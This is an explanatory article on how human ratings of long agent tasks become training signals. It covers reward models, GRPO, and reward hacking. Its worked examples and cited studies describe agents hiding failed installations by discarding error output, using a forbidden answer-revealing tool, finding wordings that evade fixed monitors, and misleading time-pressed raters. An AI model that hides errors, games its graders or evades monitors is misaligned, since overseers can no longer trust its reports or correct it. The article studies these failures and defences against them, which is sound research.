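# Training AI agents on human ratings of long tasks

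## How a human rating of a long task becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system by having people judge what it does, then using an algorithm to make the behaviour they rate highly more common. Developers have used it on most of the well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. In early uses, raters compared two short replies or video clips and could read or watch both in full. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using tools and responding to what happens, now work for hours on a single assignment, and the person judging the result may have only minutes. Some of those judgments will be wrong, and because of how training works, what the agent learns depends less on how many are wrong than on which ones.

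Suppose a company that makes home batteries asks an agent for a report on the European market. The agent spends four hours searching the web, downloading sales figures, building a spreadsheet, fitting a forecast and drafting twenty pages. A rater reads the report for half an hour and marks it acceptable or unacceptable. The intended outcome is a correct picture of the market on which the company can base a decision, but the company may not know for a year whether it got one.

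### Policy, trajectory, episode, return

The agent's policy is how its model behaves in each situation at a given point in training. The model picks among possible actions with certain probabilities, so an agent with the same policy will write a somewhat different report each time it gets the assignment.

A trajectory is the full record of what the agent observed and did on one attempt. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes it as a series of turns. In each turn, the model reasons, takes an action such as calling a search tool, and receives an observation. The model gives a final answer after the last turn, and the whole sequence earns one reward, 0 or 1. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the training methods, Zhang (2026) reports that agent trajectories typically have 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.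 Suppose the battery report takes 200 turns.

The episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define the total, the return, as a discounted sum:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to increase $J(\pi)$, the average return of a policy $\pi$ over all the trajectories it might produce. In the battery example, every reward before the end is zero, so the return is $\gamma^{T}$ times the final mark. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a pass after 200 turns counts for 0.13 and a pass after 100 turns for 0.37, which gives the agent an incentive to finish sooner. With $\gamma = 1$, delay does not reduce the return.

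The discount and the end of the episode both affect the agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead a consequence can be and still influence the agent's present choice. If the episode ends when the rater submits the rating, the company's losses a year later affect the return only to the extent that the rater foresaw them and rated the report lower.

### The rating and the model that imitates it

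Training takes far too many attempts for a person to rate each one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled up a workaround for video games and simulated robots, where a system may need thousands of hours of experience. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. People compare pairs of short clips from those attempts. A second network, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to predict which clip a person would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

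The link between predicted reward and human choice is a simple formula. If the reward model gives two clips the totals $r_1$ and $r_2$, it predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance and a lead of three points 95%. Training the reward model means moving its totals until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors answered the average query in three to five. Between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough for a whole experiment, with feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. A rater who has to compare two market reports enjoys none of that economy.

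*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often all called "the reward". The first is what the developers want, which here is a report with accurate figures and a sound forecast. Experts with no time limit could usually judge whether a report meets that standard, but they are too expensive for large-scale training. The second is the score that an actual rater gives under time pressure. These raters overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The third is the cheap automatic score from the reward model, which learned from the raters and so has the same weaknesses.

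Collecting more ratings makes the reward model match the raters' judgments more closely, but it doesn't make those judgments a better measure of the intended outcome. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. But Lang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, when raters see only part of what happened, even unlimited comparisons select the policy whose work looks best to the rater. In their example, an agent hides errors from an installation log.

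### From a score to a change in behaviour

Several algorithms use scores to update a model. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks into four steps. The paper covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, but the steps are the same when a reward model supplies the score.

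1. The current policy makes a group of attempts at the same task.
2. The scorer gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. An update makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the actions in the others less likely.

Suppose the agent writes the battery report eight times and the reward model accepts three, scoring those 1 and the rest 0. The average score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each accepted report has an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. Training then shifts the agent's probabilities slightly towards whatever the three accepted reports had in common, and the cycle starts again with another assignment.

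Only differences in score within the group affect training, so if the scorer accepts all eight reports, or none, the policy learns nothing from them. Training can amplify only behavior that the policy already shows occasionally. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a way of answering that starts with zero probability stays at zero. This applies to bad habits too, so padding can spread only after it appears in some attempt.

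Most RLHF set-ups add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why strong optimisation is risky without a good scorer. Early in training, the automatic score tracks real quality. Later, the policy moves into kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial marks of quality can dominate the score. The result is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task would reject if they understood it.

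Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, because behaviours with above-average scores become more common and the others less common. Saying that a rating scheme gives an agent an "incentive" to pad its reports means, similarly, that padded reports score above average, so training makes padding more common. This does not imply that the model wants high marks, or that it represents the rater at all. Whether a model could come to pursue reward itself is a separate question.

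### One mark for two hundred steps

Suppose the agent copies a 2022 sales figure into the 2024 column at step 40, then does the remaining 160 steps competently with the wrong number. If the rater notices and fails the report, the update makes all 200 steps less likely, including the careful ones. If the rater misses the error, the update makes it more likely, along with everything else the agent did. Basic GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so, as Zhang notes, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*.

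Averaging over many attempts eases this problem. A step that tends to appear in high-scoring reports will become more likely in the long run, whatever happened in any one attempt. But averaging only measures how a step is associated with the score, and Zhang gives a small proof that this association may not reveal even whether the step helped. In the battery report example, suppose the agent queries a paid database exactly when a free one is down, the log does not record outages, and every report passes. In one possible case, the reports that used the paid database needed it to pass, and it would have done no harm to the rest. In another, it was unnecessary during outages and would have spoiled the reports written when the free database was up. The paid query helps on average in the first case and harms on average in the second, yet the logs and scores are identical.

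Some methods divide credit more finely. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole trajectory with comparisons between individual steps, because the step comparisons are noisy. It reports the best average success on two benchmarks among the methods it compares. Such methods are more fundamentally limited because they still divide up the final score. If a rater wrongly accepted the report, a better division gives more precise credit to the steps that led to that acceptance.

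Another response is to change what the grader looks at. *Outcome-based grading* scores work by its results, while *process-based grading* scores the steps by whether they look sound, without waiting for results. For the battery report, an outcome-based grader would wait a year and compare the forecast with actual sales. A process-based grader would go through the log and approve or reject the choice of sources, the spreadsheet formulas and the forecasting method. The rater with half an hour does neither fully. They grade the finished report, but because no results are in yet, the grade depends on how convincing the report looks.

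A grader who checks only the final answer cannot tell careful reasoning from a lucky guess, and Wang and colleagues argue that this encourages guessing and invented justifications. A grader who scores each step can be misled by work that only looks good. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, cites an experiment in which researchers trained a policy against a model that scores reasoning steps. When they rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

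### When the worse policy wins

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average score that a policy's work deserves, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average score it receives. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, define the evaluation error of the policy as the difference:

$$\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

A positive value means that raters think too well of the work on average. Now compare two policies, A and B, where A is truly better. Training favours B if B receives the higher score, that is, if $J_{\text{obs}}(B) > J_{\text{obs}}(A)$. Writing each received score as the deserved score plus the error gives

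$$J(B) + \Delta(B) > J(A) + \Delta(A)$$

and moving the terms around gives

$$\Delta(B) - \Delta(A) > J(A) - J(B).$$

The worse policy, B, receives a higher score than the better one when its extra evaluation error exceeds the true value it loses. Li and colleagues, building on a result of Lang and colleagues, state this for the case where B has the highest received score of any policy. B might then tie with the better policy, so the condition becomes that the extra error is at least equal to the lost value.

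Raters can favor the less accurate of two policies, as in this hypothetical example. Policy A spends most of its four hours checking figures, and 60% of its reports are correct. Policy B spends less time checking and more on confident prose and attractive charts, and 50% of its reports are correct. Suppose raters accept every correct report, along with 20% of A's incorrect reports, whose faults are fairly easy to see, and 60% of B's. They then accept 68% of all A's reports and 80% of all B's.

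| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved score, $J$ | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Share of failures that raters accept | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Received score, $J_{\text{obs}}$ | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80 |
| Evaluation error, $\Delta$ | 0.08 | 0.30 |

B gains 0.22 from evaluation error and loses 0.10 in real success, so training reinforces B. It would do so as long as raters accepted more than 36% of B's failures. The assumption that raters accept every correct report favors A. If they also rejected a fifth of A's correct reports, perhaps because they took honest caveats as weakness, A's score would drop to 0.56, and B would outscore A if raters accepted more than 12% of its failures.

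In real training, A and B are usually better thought of as two habits of one model, each of which shows up in some attempts. If the model starts with an even mix of the two, its average received score is 0.74 and its true success rate is 55%. As B replaces A, the score climbs to 0.80 and success falls to 50%. A developer who watches only the score sees steady improvement. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse when reward rises while correctness falls in this way, and show that what developers observe during training is in general not enough to detect the wrongly accepted answers. Their remedy needs outside information from audits that establish whether some of the answers were really correct.

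### Random noise and systematic error

The failure in the table came from raters treating the two policies' failures differently. Suppose instead that they accept 20% of all failures, whoever produced them. A then scores 0.68 and B 0.60, and A wins. More generally, if raters wrongly accept a fixed share $f$ of failures and wrongly reject a fixed share $g$ of successes, a policy with success rate $p$ scores on average

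$$f + (1 - f - g)\,p$$

which rises with $p$ as long as $f + g$ is below 1. The order of the policies survives, and only the distance between them shrinks, from 0.10 to 0.08 in this case.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes between random and systematic scoring errors. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the work is actually right or wrong. It is *systematic* if its probability also depends on the task or on something else about the work, for instance because the scorer accepts any answer that contains a certain word. A policy can learn to exploit only systematic errors, in this example by producing that word.

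Rad and colleagues predict that random errors slow training but don't change where it ends, provided the scorer does better than chance. Experiments give this a fair amount of support. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a language model on short programming problems and inverted all the scores in randomly chosen groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the final result stayed within one percentage point of training with clean scores, though at 20% the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. When they inverted 10% of individual attempts instead, the loss was larger, with a best result of 0.864 against 0.900 with clean scores, but this comes from only two runs. They did not model a scorer with persistent blind spots.

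Random errors can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning. Gupta and Joshi report this effect when the training budget is fixed, as it always is in practice. In one study they cover, a Qwen model lost about four points on a mathematics test when the scores on 40% of questions were randomly inverted, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also argues that real-world noise is often not purely random.

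Systematic errors have quite different effects, at least when the checker accepts bad work. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums with decimals, where the right answer is always known, and planted faults in the checker. When it rejected correct answers in one common format, the models dropped the format and then learned almost as well as before. When it accepted answers that were merely close, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled because the attempts in a group no longer differed in score. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models opened with "Certainly" and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but stopped improving early. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in this case ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6%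 with a sound checker.

The share of wrong answers that the checker accepted at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse from a fault that very few early answers triggered. So a developer who finds that raters judge today's reports accurately has learned rather little about how they will judge the reports that training is about to produce. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which compares exact rewards with deliberately degraded ones, is consistent with this. It finds that noise weakens the signal, while over-optimistic checkers do damage in every repeated run, significantly so in most.

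These experiments used automatic checkers, mostly on tasks far shorter than a market report, so applying their results to human raters is an inference. It seems safe in the main respect, because the weaknesses that Wen and colleagues list, such as approving work because it is assertive or long, depend on features of the work and are therefore systematic. However, Gupta and Joshi report that the models in the arithmetic experiments did not exploit a faulty trigger that worked only half the time. A trick that sways some raters and annoys others may be similarly hard to learn. Differences among raters offer the least protection against faults that none of them can see, because all of them will err in the same direction.

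## Raters who see only part of an agent's work

An agent that works in a terminal chooses its own commands, and its choices affect what appears in the log that a rater reads. Lang and colleagues study this with a simple example in which an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. After installing the driver, the agent can either stop or try to install CUDA. If it tries, it can use ordinary logging, so that the log shows either a success or an error, or it can add a suffix that discards error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure does not.

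The rater sees only the log. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped after installing it, or the CUDA installation may have failed without appearing in the log. Let $h$ be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log looks like this. The rater gives 1 point for installing the driver and 10 for installing CUDA, and takes off 5 points for a failed attempt, or 6 if the agent hid the failure.

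### What training rewards when the log is ambiguous

Write $s$ for the full history of what happened, $o(s)$ for the log it leaves, and $G(s)$ for its true return. The rater's belief $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability they give to history $s'$ after reading log $o$. The apparent return of a history is then

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Two histories that leave the same log have the same apparent return. Lang and colleagues assume that a rater who compares two logs usually prefers the one with the higher apparent return, and they model the odds with the same exponential formula that ordinary reward models use. Developers normally fit the reward model as if the rater had seen everything. With enough comparisons, the model learns the apparent return, $G_{\text{obs}}$, and training then raises the average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the average true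 return, $J$.

The table shows this calculation for two settings from the paper. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the rater thinks that chance is 90%.

| After the driver, the agent | $J$ (50% success, $h=0.5$) | $J_{\text{obs}}$ | $J$ (10% success, $h=0.9$) | $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
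|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any error, but discarding errors scores higher. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure is really worth −5, but the rater sees only a silent log and averages that −5 with the 1 point for an agent that stopped, which gives −2. Suppressing the error therefore gains 2 points whenever the installation fails. Logging the error scores higher only when $h$, the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure after seeing a silent log, exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

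When the chance of success is 10%, the agent should stop. But a suspicious rater reads the silent log as a probable cover-up, so training favours an attempt that nearly always fails, because the rater can see from the error that the agent hid nothing. This lowers the true return by 3.5 points. Making the rater more trusting would not fix the problem, because discarding errors leaves either a visible success or the same silent log as stopping, and so scores above stopping whatever the rater believes. When the chance of success is below one third, stopping has the highest true return, but no value of $h$ leads ordinary RLHF to it.

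### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate a policy's evaluation error into two parts. The overestimation error $\bar E^+$ is the average amount by which apparent return exceeds true return, counting histories that look better than they are and entering zero for the rest. The underestimation error $\bar E^-$ does the same for histories that look worse than they are. Together they give

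$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

Two definitions compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy, here the truly best one. The policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference, so its work looks better partly because the rater overrates more of it. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$, so the rater underrates less of its work, but at the expense of real value. Discarding errors in the 50% setting raises $\bar E^+$ from 0 to 1.5. Making the doomed attempt in the 10% setting cuts $\bar E^-$ from 5.4 to 0. A more familiar case of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

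Their main theorem applies when observations depend deterministically on what happened. If RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best, and would not select the truly best policy, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the inequality in the previous section. A worse policy can be selected only if its evaluation error is larger, and that error can grow only if $\bar E^+$ rises or $\bar E^-$ falls. The definitions don't require the agent to intend anything.

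Another of their examples shows how a silent log can lead to both failures. After installing Python, the agent should try to install NumPy, a numerical library. It can install NumPy quietly, which leaves no message if it succeeds, use a verbose option, which prints a long confirmation that the rater counts as a loss of 1 point, or skip NumPy, which also leaves a silent log. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success. If the rater thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success, training pushes the agent to the verbose option, which loses half a point on average. If the rater puts that chance at 90%, the agent skips NumPy, since the silent log already earns most of the credit. The switch comes at 30%, and training never selects the quiet installation that the rater wants, however much the rater trusts a silent log.

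The researchers checked these results in simulation by fitting reward models to the choices of an artificial rater. The agent's behaviour changed exactly where the algebra predicts for CUDA, and matched the predictions in all but four settings for NumPy. The simulation confirms the calculations, but it didn't test how people read logs.

The result depends heavily on the belief $B$. Lang and colleagues note that if raters knew exactly what the policy does and reasoned perfectly, average apparent return would equal average true return. In the 50% setting, a rater who had learned that the agent always discards errors would set $h$ to 1, and the trick would score 3, against 3.5 for honest logging. Alert raters could therefore correct the problem in principle, but in practice the policy changes throughout training, and a reward model built from last month's ratings reflects how suspicious raters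 were then.

### Do raters add up results or judge decisions?

The analysis assumes that a rater imagines whole histories, averages their returns and chooses accordingly, with some noise. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic but optimistic, because they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also leave out anything the agent tells the rater directly. This matters a lot for a market report, where almost everything the rater sees is the agent's own writing, so the real problem is probably worse than the analysis suggests.

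Other research questions whether people judge by total reward at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), propose that people look at *regret*, which measures how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the stretch of behaviour, $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest average return obtainable from the situation at step $t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the average return from taking the action $a_t$ and acting optimally afterwards. A perfect decision adds nothing to regret, whatever happens next. In *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox illustrates the difference with a lottery, where a suboptimal decision can lead to the best outcome.

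The researchers tested the idea with a delivery game in which a vehicle on a grid loses points for each move and gains or loses points for what it reaches. People learned the scoring rules, then compared short paths. Across 1,812 comparisons, regret predicted their choices better than the sum of points did, and reward functions learned by assuming that people choose by regret produced better driving. Part of the reason is that the sum doesn't reflect where a path ends. Two paths that each lose two points have equal sums even if one brings the vehicle much closer to its goal.

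This objection barely applies to the CUDA example, because raters there compare complete histories. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), regret and total reward predict the same preferences when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The installation histories meet the first two conditions but not the third, since CUDA may fail by chance.

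Neither group works out how a regret-based rater would score the CUDA logs, but the calculation is short. In the 50% setting, if the rater knows the odds, trying CUDA with ordinary logging is the best choice, so it has zero regret even when it fails. Discarding errors has a regret of 0.5 and stopping has a regret of 2.5. The rater would now give full marks to a log with a visible error. An empty log could come from either of the inferior choices, so the rater would assign it their average regret of 1.5. A logged success looks the same with or without the suffix, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Ordinary logging would therefore get the best rating at any value of $h$.

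A rater who judges decisions removes the incentive to hide bad luck, so assuming that raters judge returns isn't always the optimistic assumption. But the general problem remains. In the 10% setting, a visible failed attempt has a regret of 3.5, while the suspicious rater infers a regret of 3.96 from a silent log, so overjustification still occurs. The theorem also carries over, because a policy's average regret is exactly the amount by which its $J$ falls short of the best possible. If raters forgive bad luck and punish bad decisions, an agent gains by hiding bad decisions instead, such as a skipped check.

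The evidence doesn't settle whether people judge by regret when luck matters. The original comparisons came from settings without chance, where regret is the negative of the *change in expected return*, which is the points collected plus the best prospects at the end minus the best prospects at the start. In those settings, preferring low regret is the same as preferring a high change in expected return, so the delivery data fit both accounts. For complete histories with a common start, that change is total return minus a constant, which is what Lang and colleagues assume. Knox's talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* presents as a hypothesis the claim that people who rate language models judge by regret.

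### Teaching raters how to judge

Developers may be able to choose which rule raters follow. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They compared each with a control group and measured how well the target rule predicted people's choices.

Displaying each path's regret or point total moved people's ratings significantly towards the displayed quantity, with around 40 subjects in each condition. However, the display requires knowing the true reward, which RLHF is supposed to discover. Training subjects to calculate either quantity also worked, with 10 subjects per condition. In a new game with different rewards, subjects trained to add up points still did so more than the control group, but training in regret had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, and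 subjects in that condition did report more trouble concentrating. The control group's ratings were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

Rewording the question takes far less work. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" caused a small but statistically significant shift towards point totals. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, but with only nine subjects per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest one.

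The experiment most relevant to the CUDA calculation added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit, so that regret and change in expected return differ. Neither of the two new questions moved people significantly towards the measure it was meant to encourage. The one meant to encourage change in expected return instead moved them significantly towards regret. This is weak evidence that wording can make people attend to decisions over outcomes, and it suggests that developers can't yet predict which wording will do so.

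Training people to follow a rule more closely doesn't guarantee a better reward function either. Subjects trained to add up points followed that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers did worse than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to point totals not fully determining the underlying reward. In all these experiments, people also saw the full path. Training may help a rater interpret an ambiguous log more sensibly, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

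### When a model of the rater recovers the intended reward

A developer could instead leave the raters alone and correct for what they can't see. Suppose the developer knows $B$ exactly. They can then search for a return function which, once averaged over the rater's beliefs, reproduces the rater's choices. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines the true return function up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, which they define as

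$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ turns the returns of histories into the averages that the rater perceives, and $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change in returns that leaves all those averages the same. The matrix $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ adds up the rewards of states, so $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ contains the returns that some choice of state rewards could produce. If only the zero change belongs to both sets, perfect data determine the intended return function and therefore the best policy.

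In the CUDA example, the ambiguity remains even when the developer's model of the rater is perfect. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the developer can learn only their average value, 10 points, from the comparisons. Values of 10 and 10 fit the data, but so do 110 for success with errors discarded and −90 for success with ordinary logging. An agent trained on the second pair would discard errors.

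The NumPy example has no such gap. Its only ambiguous log could mean either a quiet success or no attempt. The states that make up "no attempt" also occur in histories with unambiguous logs, so comparisons involving those histories determine its value. That value and the average then determine the value of a quiet success, provided the rater gives quiet success some probability. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on whether the hidden possibilities overlap with things that raters can judge separately, and there may be none even when a lot of information is hidden.

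In three of four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action, correcting for the rater's beliefs led to the right one. The correction failed in the CUDA setting with a 50% success rate. It worked in the CUDA setting with a 10% success rate, but theory predicts an ambiguity there too, and the researchers attributed that result to luck.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) generalises the condition. A model of the rater's beliefs is *complete* if every difference between candidate rewards that changes the true returns also changes the returns the rater perceives. Otherwise, the ratings leave the true returns ambiguous. This ambiguity doesn't depend on the true return function, so a developer who has a belief model could check for it before collecting any ratings.

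The hard part is getting the belief model $\mathbf{B}$. Lang and colleagues show that small errors in $\mathbf{B}$ cause only small errors in the recovered returns, but only where there is no ambiguity to begin with. A person skimming thousands of lines of log doesn't assign probabilities to complete histories, and different people will suspect different things. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling the rater's expectations about a few features that matter, or mixing cheap ratings of partial records with some expensive ratings of full ones. For a four-hour market report, paying for some full reviews looks much more practical than writing down $\mathbf{B}$.

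### Letting a monitor read the whole record

Li and colleagues try to fill in the missing evidence automatically. They describe training as an *evaluation-side partially observable game* between an agent and a monitor, both language models. The agent earns a reward based on the part of its work that the evaluator sees. The monitor reads the entire trajectory and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports none. A third model, the verifier, stays fixed during training and checks the monitor's report. The monitor earns $+c$ for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no deception and $-c$ for anything else. The agent loses reward in proportion to the score of any accusation the verifier upholds.

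With a perfect verifier, the agent is provably honest and the monitor accurate at every equilibrium of the game. This requires that some truly best policy is honest, and that the expected penalty for each dishonest policy exceeds what that policy gains from extra evaluation error. If the verifier makes mistakes, the error in its expected score must always be less than $c/2$, and the penalty must be large enough to allow for the mistakes. The scores of a right and a wrong report differ by at least $c$, so errors smaller than $c/2$ can't reverse their order.

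The experiments began with agents that ordinary reinforcement learning had already made deceptive. In one task, SearchQA, agents answer factual questions and have access to a forbidden tool that reveals the answers. After ordinary training, all three agents used the tool on more than 99% of questions. Training against the monitor reduced this to 0.0%, and the agents then answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the tool, compared with 16% to 33% before any reinforcement learning. In a role-playing task where agents have a mistake or a hidden motive to confess, deception fell from 31%–93% to 6%–9%, though with wide margins of error.

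Monitors that didn't adapt did much worse in several cases. Under one fixed monitor, deception declined early in training, then rose sharply as the agent found wordings the monitor missed. With a 4-billion-parameter agent on SearchQA, an untrained version of the new monitor left use of the forbidden tool at 97%. But in a simulated shopping task, an 8-billion-parameter agent had an honest success rate of 80.5% under the same untrained monitor and 85.9% under the trained one, with overlapping margins of error. A trained monitor with 3 billion parameters supervised the 8-billion-parameter agent about as well as a larger one.

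The verifier was a weak point. It normally checks first that the passages a monitor quotes appear in the record. Without that check, it approved about half of the invalid accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time. The researchers report estimated errors below $c/2$ for the versions that worked. Their estimates are twice the larger of the verifier's two average error rates, but the theorem concerns the worst error on any input. The experiments therefore don't establish that the guarantee applies, because an agent under training searches for those worst inputs.

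These agents had at most 8 billion parameters and were trained without human ratings, and their use of forbidden tools was plain from the record. The method also needs a complete record. It would probably succeed in the CUDA example, because the agent's command still shows the suffix that discarded the error. It would not help with a fact missing from the trajectory, such as an outdated figure in a source that the agent never checked. Nor does it address overjustification. An agent that prints the verbose NumPy log deceives nobody, so the monitor has nothing to report, and a distrustful rater still marks that log higher than the quiet installation.

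## Raters short of time

The rater in the CUDA example goes wrong because the log leaves something out. Raters can also go wrong when nothing is missing, if they don't have time to read it all. Wen and colleagues tested this in a study that took 150 hours of human work. They trained small language models with RLHF, then checked whether raters with limited time could still tell right answers from wrong ones. This early study, from 2024, tested single answers rather than long agentic tasks, and other researchers have since found serious faults in one of its two parts.

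### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. The 35 raters were native English speakers from a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. Reading a passage that long takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, so they could only skim it.

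The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the supplied tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. For both tasks, the researchers recruited more people than they needed and dropped those who did badly in a training round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued.

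Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B on existing answers and arguments and Deepseek-Coder-7B on reference solutions. They tried two rewards for the reading questions. The task-specific reward came from a model trained on 8,525 judgments of answers and arguments by people who had no time limit. The general reward came from a model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two replies to their prompt and choose the better one.

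For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in. Raters in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the stand-in gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed. The stand-in's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. The correlation between true correctness and raters' verdicts was only 0.49.

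### Approval rose and correctness did not

For each task, the raters judged the models' answers to 250 questions from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which model had produced which answer. The table gives the results in percentages, with changes in percentage points. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approved, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

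| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by raters | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Correctness | little change | −1.8 | little change |
| Share of ratings that were wrong | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False positive rate | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

On the reading task, about two in five of the raters' verdicts were wrong even before the model was trained. After it was trained with the task-specific reward, more than half were wrong.

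Let $w$ be the share of all ratings that approve a wrong answer and $m$ the share that reject a right one. The share of wrong ratings is then $w+m$, while evaluation error, which is approval minus correctness, is $w-m$. With the general reward, $w+m$ rose by 7.4 points and $w-m$ by 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2 points, so wrong approvals rose by 9.3 points and wrong rejections fell by 1.9. Nearly all the change therefore came from raters approving more wrong answers, as in deceptive inflation.

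With the task-specific reward, by contrast, wrong approvals rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5 when correctness was held constant. So the raters became both more trusting and worse at recognising right answers, and the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out in the approval figure. In programming, the whole change came from wrong approvals, which rose by about 14 points.

In each of the three conditions, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes on the trained model's work. The average increase was statistically significant in all three, but only barely in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten raters.

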